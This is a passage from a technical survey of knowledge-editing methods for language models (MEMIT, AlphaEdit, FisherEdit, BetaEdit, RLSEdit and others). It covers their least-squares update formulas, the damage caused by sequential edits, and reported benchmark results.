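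The decline of Llama-3-8B is more credible because it appears on several tests. Its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also got much worse at XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe. Suresh and Hariharan ran only AlphaEdit, so their study confirms its scores but does not test its lead over MEMIT.

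### Measuring damage weight by weight

AlphaEdit and MEMIT both judge an edit by what happens to the outputs of one layer. FisherEdit, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, judges it by what happens to the model's predictions. They measure the damage as the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the edit. For a small change in the weights, it is approximately

$$\tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2, \qquad F_{ij} = \text{the average of } \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^{2},$$

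where $\mathcal L$ is the model's loss on an example. $F_{ij}$ is large if the loss reacts strongly to that one weight. The editor estimates it from 1,000 MMLU questions and uses it to weight the penalty:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert \Delta K_E - R \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K_p \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2.$$

Each row of $\Delta$ appears in its own part of this sum, so the problem separates into one least-squares problem per row. Let $\delta_i$ and $R_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $\Delta$ and $R$, and let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with the $i$-th row of $F$ on its diagonal. Setting the gradient to zero gives

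$$\delta_i = R_i K_E^T\,\big(K_E K_E^T + K_p K_p^T + \lambda D_i\big)^{-1}.$$

In MEMIT's formula, all rows share one inverse. Here each row has its own. For a single fact and no earlier edits, the formula becomes

$$\delta_i = \frac{r_i\,k^T D_i^{-1}}{\lambda + k^T D_i^{-1} k},$$

so $D_i$ plays the role of $C_0$, with different values for each output entry. The rows are no longer multiples of one vector, and the update for one fact generally doesn't have rank one.

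The Fisher weights are closely related to $C_0$. For a single token, the derivative of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $g_i k_j$, where $g_i$ is the derivative with respect to the $i$-th entry of the layer's output, so $F_{ij}$ is an average of $g_i^2 k_j^2$. The diagonal of $C_0$ averages only $k_j^2$, so the Fisher weights add information about which outputs affect the prediction. However, they omit the information in the off-diagonal entries of $C_0$, which record whether two entries of the key rise and fall together.

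FisherEdit also assumes that the edit is small enough for the approximation to hold and that MMLU questions represent what the model should retain. But it takes much less time to prepare than AlphaEdit. On one GPU, computing $F$ took 18 minutes, while computing AlphaEdit's projectors took almost 11 hours.

The weights in $F$ carry useful information. When Yang and colleagues set them all to the same value, specificity on Llama-3 fell from 75.7 to 72.2, and random values lowered all three scores. FisherEdit's advantage over AlphaEdit is smaller and less clear. In three runs with different orders of edits, specificity was 73.9 for FisherEdit and 73.8 for AlphaEdit. Generalization differed more, at 92.7 and 90.2, but one would not expect a better measure of damage to help there. FisherEdit's advantage is clearer on tests outside the edited facts. AlphaEdit lowered Llama-3's scores on programming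 and graduate-level science questions, while FisherEdit kept them stable.

### Curvature and the null space of the weights

CrispEdit, which Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues introduced in 2026, combines a measure based on predictions with a hard threshold like AlphaEdit's. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the editor estimates how sharply the model's general abilities react to changes in each direction of the weights, the curvature, and allows edits only where the curvature is close to zero. It uses a standard approximation known as K-FAC, which for one weight matrix measures the damage as

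$$\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma\,\Delta\,C\,\Delta^T), \qquad \Gamma = E[g g^T], \quad C = E[k k^T].$$

This is the preservation term with the output directions also weighted, by $\Gamma$. If $\mu_i$ is the eigenvalue of $C$ for a key direction and $\gamma_a$ is the eigenvalue of $\Gamma$ for an output direction, the curvature for the pair is $\gamma_a \mu_i$. An edit can therefore use a key direction that is heavily used in ordinary text, as long as it changes the output only along directions that hardly affect predictions. AlphaEdit excludes such a key direction for every output direction.

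K-FAC keeps the correlations between key entries that FisherEdit discards, but it assumes that keys and gradients vary independently. The threshold brings back AlphaEdit's problem because it treats directions with small but nonzero curvature as free to change. Yang and colleagues object that a hard projection can also remove what the edit needs, but their tables don't include CrispEdit, so the objection is untested for that method.

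LOKI, by Eskandar and colleagues, confines changes to key directions that $W_0$ maps to zero, so it needs neither stored keys nor gradients from old examples. They justify this with a theorem that $W_0$ maps a direction to zero if it is orthogonal to every key the layer received in training. Each training step adds products of an output gradient and a key to the matrix, so it can't change the matrix's output for such a direction. For that output to be zero, the random initial weights must also map the direction to zero. The theorem concerns keys during training, so Eskandar and colleagues have to assume that the finished model produces similar ones.

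Even with these assumptions, the theorem shows only that $W_0$ maps every unused direction to zero. A guarantee of preservation would need the converse, that every direction $W_0$ maps to zero is unused, and the dimensions of the matrix alone make that doubtful. If the training keys span the whole space, there are no unused directions and the theorem holds trivially. In the worked example, LOKI could not make any edit, because $W_0$ is the identity matrix and maps no direction to zero.

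The measurements partly support LOKI. Eskandar and colleagues computed the distance between its subspace and AlphaEdit's in five layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The distance was 2.4 to 3.2, compared with 3.7 to 5.0 for random subspaces of the same size, so the two subspaces are related but far from identical. In an ablation with 1,000 successive zsRE edits, the projector raised the share of unrelated answers left unchanged from 49% to 88%, and success on the edited facts from 83% to 91%.

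That is a large effect, but the alternative was gradient descent with no projection. LOKI also searches for its weight changes by gradient descent and picks different layers for each fact, so its lead over AlphaEdit on the same test (an average of 0.89 against 0.76) doesn't show that its projector is better. A test with neighboring subjects, as in CounterFact, would be a better check than zsRE of whether the directions that $W_0$ maps to zero are safe to change.

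## Making edits one after another

Facts change at different times, so maintaining a model eventually means editing weights that earlier edits have already changed. Solving the least-squares problem separately for each fact gives a different matrix from solving it once for all of them. Each new problem starts from the current matrix and measures damage only on the keys in $C_0$, which come from ordinary text, so it leaves out the facts that earlier edits added.

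### How a later edit disturbs an earlier one

Let $W_t$ be the matrix after edit $t$, which has key $k_t$, residual $r_t = v_t - W_{t-1}k_t$ and leverage $s_t = k_t^T C_0^{-1} k_t$. An exact edit adds $\Delta_t = r_t k_t^T C_0^{-1}/s_t$, so the output for the key $k_j$ of an earlier edit moves by

$$\Delta_t k_j = \frac{k_t^T C_0^{-1} k_j}{s_t}\; r_t.$$

This is the crosstalk that a batch edit removes through $D^{-1}$.

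In the worked example, the first edit stored $(1, 1) \to (1, 3)$ and also changed the output for $(1, 0)$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.2)$. Suppose a second edit restores the original output for $(1, 0)$, so its residual is $r_2 = (0, -0.2)$. The key $(1, 0)$ has a leverage of 1/9, and its overlap with $(1, 1)$ is also 1/9, so the first fact's output moves by the whole second residual, from $(1, 3)$ to $(1, 2.8)$. If the second edit had raised the output for $(1, 0)$ by 5, the first fact's output would also have risen by 5. A batch edit with the same two facts stores both exactly.

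The order of the edits matters. Editing $(1, 1)$ moves the output for $(1, 0)$ by only a tenth of the residual, because $(1, 1)$ has ten times the leverage. Alternating between the two edits would shrink the error tenfold each round, and the matrix would approach the batch solution, but editors normally make each edit only once.

One edit in GPT-2 XL typically moves other outputs by about 1/80 of its residual. If later edits have unrelated residuals of similar size, $n$ of them move an earlier output by about $\sqrt{n}/80$ of one residual. The disturbance is as large as the original edit after about 6,400 edits, which is also the limit on how many independent keys an exact batch can have. Edits to similar subjects would interfere sooner because their keys overlap more.

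### Recursive least squares

The remedy is to include the earlier facts in the objective. For single facts with a penalty, the objective after $t$ edits is

$$\lambda\,\lVert W K_0 - W_0 K_0 \rVert_F^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2.$$

With $A_t = \lambda C_0 + \sum_{i \le t} k_i k_i^T$, the best matrix satisfies

$$W_t A_t = \lambda W_0 C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^T.$$

Subtracting the same equation for $t-1$ and using $A_{t-1} = A_t - k_t k_t^T$ gives

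$$(W_t - W_{t-1})\,A_t = (v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^T, \qquad \Delta_t = r_t k_t^T A_t^{-1}.$$

This is MEMIT's update for one fact, with the earlier keys added to the matrix it inverts. If the keys and targets stay fixed, a sequence of these updates produces exactly the same weight matrix as a single batch, regardless of the order of the facts. The update does not use the earlier targets, so the program only has to keep a running sum of $k_i k_i^T$.

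This method is called recursive least squares. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) uses it as a reference solver for a different kind of memory and notes that starting from a nonzero matrix corresponds to penalizing distance from that matrix. In model editing, that matrix is $W_0$.

With $\lambda = 1$ in the worked example, the two steps add up to a change of $(2/21,\ 20/21)$ in the second row, the same as the batch formula gives. The second step moves the first fact's output by $-0.005$; the shift would be $-0.011$ if the inverse left out the earlier key.

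AlphaEdit's update has the same structure, with the identity matrix in place of $\lambda C_0$ and all keys projected by $P$. As written, its penalty applies only to the current weight change. But combined with the term for earlier keys, it penalizes the total distance from the original weights, again if the targets are fixed.

### Why the equivalence fails in practice

An editor searches for each target using the model already changed by earlier edits. The final matrix is still the batch solution for those targets, but a batch edit of the original model would have used different targets. If earlier edits have made the model harder to steer, the search may need a larger residual, which causes more damage and makes the next search even harder.

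Editing several layers adds another discrepancy. A change to layer 4 alters the keys at layer 5, so the stored keys and $C_0$ for layer 5 no longer match the inputs it receives. If only one layer is edited, its keys do not change, because everything before $W_{proj}$ stays the same.

These discrepancies may greatly reduce efficacy. Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J in one batch with an efficacy of 96.7%. In the BetaEdit paper, Liu and colleagues ran MEMIT on the same model one fact at a time, with the earlier keys included. Efficacy was 95.0% after 5,000 edits and zero after 10,000. The two studies may differ in other settings, but from the equivalence alone we would expect similar results.

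### BetaEdit's theorem

Counting earlier edits when computing a new one protects those edits and also preserves the model's general abilities. To explain the second effect, Liu and colleagues compare two sequences of MEMIT updates, one with the earlier keys in the inverse and one without. They state that the total weight change $\lVert \sum_t \Delta_t \rVert_F$ is always smaller in the sequence that includes the earlier keys. They reason that including these keys shifts each new update away from directions that previous edits have used, so successive updates add up less.

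The theorem assumes that edits do not conflict, meaning that $\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_j \rangle_F \ge 0$ for every pair of updates. This excludes sequences in which a later edit cancels an earlier one.

Even with this assumption, the inequality does not always hold, so the theorem is better read as describing a tendency. If the keys have no overlap, the two methods make identical updates. The inequality can even reverse in the worked example. Let $\lambda = 1$ and let the second edit, at key $(1, 0)$, raise the first output by 1, so that its residual is orthogonal to the first edit's. The inner product of the updates is then zero for both methods. The squared norm of the total change is 0.9199 with the earlier key and 0.9186 without it, because protecting the earlier key requires an additional change in another direction.

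Measurements support that tendency. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the total weight change grew much more slowly when the update accounted for earlier edits. Liu and colleagues also tried simpler ways to restrain the updates, by doubling $\lambda$ from 15,000 to 30,000, replacing the earlier keys with keys of randomly chosen subjects, or using RECT's sparser updates. All three slowed the growth somewhat but noticeably reduced editing performance. The random keys are the most informative control because they strengthen the penalty without protecting the edited facts.

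Efficacy after 2,000 edits was zero in Qwen3-4B, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B without the earlier keys, and between 95.6% and 98.0% with them.

BetaEdit also recomputes its projector every 1,000 edits. These are the efficacies after 10,000 edits, made one at a time, where all three editors count earlier edits and success again requires the model's top prediction:

| Model and dataset | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
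|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, zsRE | 90.0 | 0.0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.0 | 88.3 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 93.2 | 0.0 | 96.6 |

BetaEdit was the only editor that worked in all six cases. But its specificity in Llama-3 on CounterFact fell from 21.8% to 10.2%, so the model answered fewer than half as many neighboring facts correctly as before.

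*EvoEdit* (2025) also updates its projector as edits accumulate. It criticizes AlphaEdit because the term for earlier keys grows with every edit and increasingly constrains new edits. But a batch solution would have to satisfy the same growing set of constraints, so the growth is not a fault in itself. A projector that excludes earlier keys also restricts new edits, because each independent key removes one direction. In Llama-3-8B, 10,000 such keys would leave at most 4,336 of the 14,336 directions.

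This protection depends on edits having distinct keys. When Liu and colleagues edited at the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject, efficacy in Llama-3 was only 54.7% after 300 edits and zero by 2,000, even when the method accounted for earlier edits. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys overlap heavily. Liu and colleagues expect similar trouble when many edits share a subject.

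### Gradual and catastrophic forgetting

Early work on long sequences used editors that did not account for previous edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time and tracked how well the models retained old edits, took on new ones and performed four language-understanding tasks. With ROME, the model at first forgot earlier edits slowly and lost some of its general ability. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, it abruptly forgot nearly all earlier edits, failed the language-understanding tasks and could no longer be edited. Models edited with MEMIT forgot about a third as many facts as those edited with ROME, and GPT-J reached this point only after about 1,400 edits.

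The distance between the edited layer and its original weights also rose slowly and then jumped. With ROME, a single edit caused the jump. That edit moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit, and it also disabled the model when it was made first. Other researchers later traced such failures to the mismatched keys in ROME's code. With MEMIT, by contrast, the edit that broke the model at the end of a sequence was harmless when it was made first, so the damage must have accumulated.

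### Growing weights

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) extended the sequence to 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. In Llama-3-8B, the norm of the edited matrices rose with every update, ending at more than ten times the original with MEMIT and twice the original with AlphaEdit.

Larger weights produce larger outputs, which make up a larger share of the hidden state. Before editing, layer 8 contributed about 1% of the summed norms of all the attention and MLP outputs. After 10,000 edits, it contributed 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together contributed 85%. Gupta and colleagues use the term "importance hacking" for this effect, in which the edited layers' outputs overwhelm those of the rest of the model. This makes the edits succeed, but the model's other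 abilities lose the information they depend on.

They propose two changes to MEMIT. One stops the search for a target value as soon as the new object is the most probable answer in all the contexts used. Without this rule, MEMIT's edited facts in Llama-3 had an average probability of 77%, compared with 49% for facts the model had learned in training. The other adds a penalty on the size of the weight change:

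$$\Delta = R K_E^T\,(\lambda C_0 + K_E K_E^T + \lambda_n I)^{-1}.$$

This formula requires $R$ to be the residual on the current weights, so in a sequence the penalty limits each step rather than the total distance from the original matrix. It also contains no earlier keys. The editor with both changes is called ENCORE. These are the results for Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits:

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Score |
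|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 57.2 |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 71.9 |
| ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 73.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 61.9 |
| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.5 | 72.8 |
| EMMET with early stopping | 93.0 | 86.1 | 55.7 | 74.4 |

With early stopping alone, AlphaEdit's editing scores come close to ENCORE's, and EMMET's are slightly higher than ENCORE's. The main argument for the norm penalty is that the model edited with ENCORE kept its original performance on six other tasks throughout the sequence. This result is consistent with the idea that large outputs cause the loss of general ability, but it does not prove it, because smaller updates also disturb the preserved keys less.

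### RLSEdit

A penalty on the total distance from the original weights fits naturally into recursive least squares. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert W K_i - V_i \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W K_0 - W_0 K_0 \rVert_F^2 + \rho\,\lVert W - W_0 \rVert_F^2,$$

where $K_i$ and $V_i$ hold the keys and targets of batch $i$. (Their paper writes the two weights as $\mu^2$ and $\lambda^2$.) Their editor, RLSEdit, updates the inverse of $A_t = \lambda C_0 + \rho I + \sum_i K_i K_i^T$ after each batch by solving a system only as large as that batch. The cost of an update therefore doesn't grow with the number of previous edits. Computing the updates took between 1.37 and 1.79 times as long with AlphaEdit.

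The objective also limits the damage. At $W_0$, both penalties are zero, so the minimum can't exceed the squared residuals measured on the original matrix. It follows that

$$\mathrm{tr}\big((W_t - W_0)\,C_0\,(W_t - W_0)^T\big) \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert V_i - W_0 K_i \rVert_F^2.$$

The limit becomes looser with every edit. Wang and colleagues also prove that, if $\lambda$ and $\rho$ stay constant and the statistics of the edits stabilize, the matrix approaches the best fit to the edited facts alone. Preserving the original outputs eventually has no influence unless its weight grows in proportion to the number of edits. The proof requires the edited keys to cover all the relevant directions. If Llama-3 has 14,336 such directions, 10,000 edits cannot cover them.

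These are their results on CounterFact after 10,000 edits in batches of 100, averaged over three runs:

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, RLSEdit | 89.9 | 72.8 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 53.1 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 94.1 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
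| Qwen2.5-7B, RLSEdit | 94.5 | 68.6 | 73.4 |

RLSEdit also preserved Llama-3's scores on general knowledge, mathematics and programming better than the other editors. In one programming task, after 4,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the model wrote "less than or equal" where the task required "less than", and after 10,000 it produced no usable code. The model edited with RLSEdit still solved the task.

RLSEdit retained early edits less well than later ones. At the end of the sequence, its efficacy in Llama-3 was 71.2% on the first 500 facts and 81.3% on the first 4,000, compared with 89.9% overall. Exact recursive least squares would treat all facts alike regardless of order, so this difference roughly indicates how far changing keys and targets move the method from the batch solution. The other editors retained even less of their early edits.

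### What the projector adds

For Qwen2.5, Wang and colleagues set $\rho$ to zero, so RLSEdit's objective differed from MEMIT's only in counting the earlier facts. Efficacy was 94.5%, compared with MEMIT's 53.1%, and all three scores were within two points of AlphaEdit's. Counting the earlier facts can therefore explain most of AlphaEdit's lead over MEMIT on this model, without a null space. On Llama-3, RLSEdit with $\rho = 0$ still had an efficacy of 87.0%, about 20 points above AlphaEdit's.

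The results from Liu and colleagues for Llama-3 and Qwen3 are consistent with this. When both methods accounted for earlier edits, MEMIT did better than AlphaEdit on zsRE after 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit did better on both datasets in GPT-J, so its projector, its weight penalty or both still seem to help in that model.

A method can also stabilize a sequence of edits without counting earlier ones. ENCORE does this without a projector, and its overall score of 73.7 on Llama-3 is similar to RLSEdit's, whose three scores have a harmonic mean of 72.5. The two papers used the same number of edits and the same batch size, and their MEMIT baseline scores are almost identical. Counting earlier edits is also not always enough. AlphaEdit collapsed when Yang and colleagues weakened its weight penalty, even though it still counted earlier edits.

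### Longer sequences

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, look for the vulnerable directions in the original weights instead of in a sample of keys. The singular value decomposition writes $W_0$ as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. In Llama-3-8B, keeping only the strongest of these matrices, which together account for 5% of the summed strengths, recovered about 63% of the model's performance on language-understanding tasks. Random changes to the strongest directions did much more harm than equally large changes to weak ones. That comparison may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the change is spread over fewer directions when they are strong.

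The REVIVE add-on removes every part of an update that involves a strong input or output direction. In a test on GPT-J with MEMIT, 10,000 CounterFact edits raised the norm of one edited matrix from 105.5 to 20,947 without REVIVE, but only to 163 with it. The sum of the absolute weights grew less than sixfold without REVIVE, so the much larger growth in the norm must come from a small share of the weights.

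Adding REVIVE to MEMIT raised its efficacy after 10,000 edits to Llama-3 from 62.3% to 95.6% on CounterFact and from 0.1% to 83.5% on zsRE. Models edited with AlphaEdit alone lost all their general language abilities after 8,000 edits, while models edited with REVIVE added kept an average of 86% of their original performance after 10,000. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the number of edits to 20,000, the editors with REVIVE still had much higher efficacy than those without it.

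Results over such long sequences vary greatly between studies. For AlphaEdit on Llama-3 after 10,000 zsRE edits, Zhang and colleagues report an efficacy of 90.6%, Wang and colleagues 70.0%, and Liu and colleagues zero. Liu and colleagues edited one fact at a time, while the other two groups edited in batches of 100 and so made a hundredth as many updates. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the performance of every method it tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eventually declined, though at different points in the sequence.

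Another line of work drops $C_0$. *UltraEdit* (2025) computes the smallest weight change that best fits the new facts, after normalizing its inputs with statistics updated throughout the sequence. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, this normalization limits the expected squared size of each update, and that the limit tightens as the statistics become more accurate. But the limit does not shrink to zero, so the total change can still grow with the number of edits. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, UltraEdit's average score after about 1,000 edits was between 49 and 57 on three models, far below AlphaEdit's.

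## From the layer's outputs to the model's answers

The formulas for an edit determine what one matrix returns for certain keys. Concluding that the edit changed a fact in the model requires five further assumptions: that the edited layer stores the fact, that reaching the target value produces the new answer and leaves neighboring answers unchanged, that a small squared change at one layer means a small change in the model's behavior, that a fact is one key with one value, and that the usual tests reliably measure whether an edit worked.

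### The edited layer holds the fact

Editors usually choose their layers from causal tracing averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing predicts the success of an edit fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew, traced each one, and used ROME to edit each at nine different layers. Their rewrite score is the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

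$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, this score should be higher when the tracing effect at the edited layer is strong. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

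The regression is less informative than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The choice of layer mainly explains the failures at the last layer, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. The high scores themselves are stronger evidence, because ROME overwrites facts by editing layer 6 even though tracing places many of them in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Tracing was hardly more useful for other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where it added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance.

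Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is plausible because each layer adds its output to the same hidden state, so later layers can use the residual whichever layer added it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gives a more specific explanation. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a rank-one edit is roughly equivalent to changing the activations along one direction, and a suitable direction probably exists in every MLP layer between two components that exchange the information. Least-squares editing therefore only requires the edited layer to come early enough for later layers to read what it adds at the subject's last token, which is a weaker assumption than that the layer stores the fact.

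Park and Jo found that edits to masked diffusion models also work best at the subject's last token in early to middle layers, even though attention in these models runs in both directions. The best layers only partly overlapped with those identified by tracing, so they chose layers by measuring how well edits worked.

The choice of layer still matters, but the best layer depends mostly on the model rather than on the fact being edited. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On zsRE in GPT-2 XL, the success rate was 100% with the best layer for each fact and 99.9% with the single layer. On WikiBio, a dataset with much longer texts, the rates in Gemma3-12B were 93.0% and 85.4%, while the layer selected by tracing reached 68.2%. The comparison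 favors choosing a layer for each fact, because that layer is picked after the results are known. Datta and colleagues also propose a method that takes less computation, which selects the layer where the loss gradients for the old and new answers have the largest inner product. Across editors and datasets in GPT-2 XL, this method improved the overall score by an average of 1.9% over tracing, which did better than random choice.

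A successful edit is also weak evidence that the model stored anything at the edited location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness rather than individual facts, changing the outputs of 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. With a simple intervention, heads selected for encoding truthfulness did far better than random ones. Once Wang and Veitch optimized the intervention, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and 5 of 24 randomly chosen single heads were enough on their own.

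Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give the best reply to these doubts in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, but argue that other ways of locating facts are useful. They identified the MLP layers that add information about an athlete's sport to the hidden state and fine-tuned only those. To test whether the old facts were gone, they retrained the edited models on the original answers for half of the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the old answers, compared with up to 63% when tracing had chosen the components. Edits to these layers also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. However, these were gradient edits to facts with only three possible answers, and the retraining test did not distinguish between the methods on CounterFact. The results still suggest that an editor can write a new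 answer in many places, but that removing the old one depends more on the location.

### Reaching the target produces the new answer

An edit can fail because the target value does not make the model output the new object, or because the edited weights do not produce that value. In *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) call a failed edit UnderEdit and an unwanted change to a neighboring fact OverEdit. To separate the two causes of UnderEdit, they compared the new object's perplexity when the target value was inserted directly into the model with its perplexity under the edited weights. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the gap was over 11,000 in GPT-2 XL but only 1.2 in GPT-J.

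The proposed remedy for UnderEdit is to repeat the whole edit, including the search for targets, until the gap is at most 1. In the results below, an answer counts only if it is the model's most probable output. PMET is a variant of MEMIT that searches for separate targets for the attention and MLP outputs.

| Model and editor | Rounds | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
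| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 1 | 79.0 | 22.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4 | 99.7 | 35.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 1 | 21.7 | 3.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 10 | 99.3 | 24.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1 | 99.0 | 75.0 | 69.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 2 | 99.3 | 80.7 | 66.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 1 | 91.7 | 70.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 2 | 14.3 | 9.7 | 6.7 |

In the GPT models, the targets changed little from round to round, so most of the improvement came from updating the weights again. For the edited prompt, this supports the assumption that the model usually gives the new answer once the layer's output is close to its target. But in GPT-2 XL, only a third of paraphrases produced the new answer, even when efficacy was almost perfect.

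Baghel and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the rank-one approximation in the update. But a rank-one update can reach its target exactly, as ROME's does. In MEMIT, the penalty is a more likely cause, together with the way the program spreads an edit over several layers. For one fact, one layer and a fixed target, each round supplies the fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of what is still missing, so after $n$ rounds the missing part is

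$$\Big(\frac{\lambda}{s+\lambda}\Big)^{n} r.$$

Repetition thus gradually cancels the penalty and approaches the exact edit, which disturbs the preserved outputs more. This would explain why specificity fell as efficacy rose, but it does not explain the collapse of Llama-2. If the keys and targets stay fixed, a second round can at most double each component of the update and so at most quadruple the damage. However, the second search for targets ran on an already altered model and may have found much larger residuals.

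This assumption does not protect neighboring answers, because a neighbor whose key overlaps with the edited one receives a multiple of the residual. Baghel and colleagues therefore add a term to the search that rewards keeping the original answer for one neighbor. For example, if the edit makes Honda the producer of the iPad, the same added vector must leave Apple as the producer of the iPhone 11. The resulting residual does less harm to the neighbors it reaches. With repeated MEMIT edits, this raised specificity from 52% to 86% in GPT-2 XL and from 63% to 81% in GPT-J, while generalization fell by two and four points, respectively. In Llama-2, however, adding the neighbor to PMET's search lowered efficacy from 96% to 62% and specificity from 70% to 26%.

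### A small change at one layer means a small change in behavior

The preservation term measures the squared length of a change at the edited layer. The effect on the model's predictions also depends on its direction. If an edit changes the hidden state at one token by a small vector $e$, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

$$\tfrac12\, e^T G\, e.$$

The matrix $G$ describes how strongly the rest of the model responds to a change in each direction. The preservation term effectively replaces $G$ with a multiple of the identity, which weights all directions equally. Suppose $G$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01. The change $(0.1,\ 0)$ has a squared length of 0.01 and a divergence of 0.5, while $(0,\ 3)$ has a squared length of 9 but a divergence of only 0.045.

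Later layers can produce such differences because they multiply the hidden state by learned matrices. A component that these matrices magnify can change the attention weights or which neurons activate, and further layers can enlarge the effect, while other components barely affect the output. Least-squares edits are particularly prone to this magnification. A single exact edit changes the layer's output at every token by a multiple of $r$, which was selected for its strong effect on later layers. A random vector of the same length would probably do less harm. Penalties based on the model's predictions, such as FisherEdit's, are meant to account for these differences in sensitivity.

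Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied what an edit does to the internal arrangement of related facts. They trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 artificial entities, arranged in three separate circular orders. Each relation links an entity to the one that is one to four steps away, clockwise or anticlockwise. The trained model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, and its internal vectors for the entities formed a ring as well. To measure the distortion, Nishi and colleagues collected the distances between all pairs of entity vectors in a matrix $D$ and computed

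$$\frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}} \rVert_F}{\lVert D_{\text{before}} \rVert_F}.$$

A single ROME edit that moved an answer by one step on the ring lowered recall of other facts by about 2 points. A two-step edit lowered it by about 67 points, and the distortion rose from 1.8 to over 20. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Across edits, the loss of accuracy correlated strongly with the distortion ($r^2 = 0.905$).

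Such a small network exaggerates the danger, since a single ROME edit to a language model usually leaves most other facts intact. But Nishi and colleagues saw milder damage in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose vectors for the months also form a ring. They used MEMIT to write 36 false statements about the order of the months. As the statements went from one month off to three, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a reasoning benchmark gradually fell. Statements that are further off probably also require a larger residual, so the preservation term may have risen too. Showing that the term misses this kind of damage would require comparing edits with equal preservation error but different effects on the ring.

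### A fact is one key and one value

A statement and its reverse have different subjects and therefore different keys. Unless the two keys overlap, an edit that stores B as person A's sibling has little effect when the model is asked who B's sibling is, and the model is likely to keep its old answer.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, to test such consequences. It has six kinds of questions. Their running example adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince. The last column follows from how the key is computed:

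| Criterion | Example | Is the edited name in the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | No |
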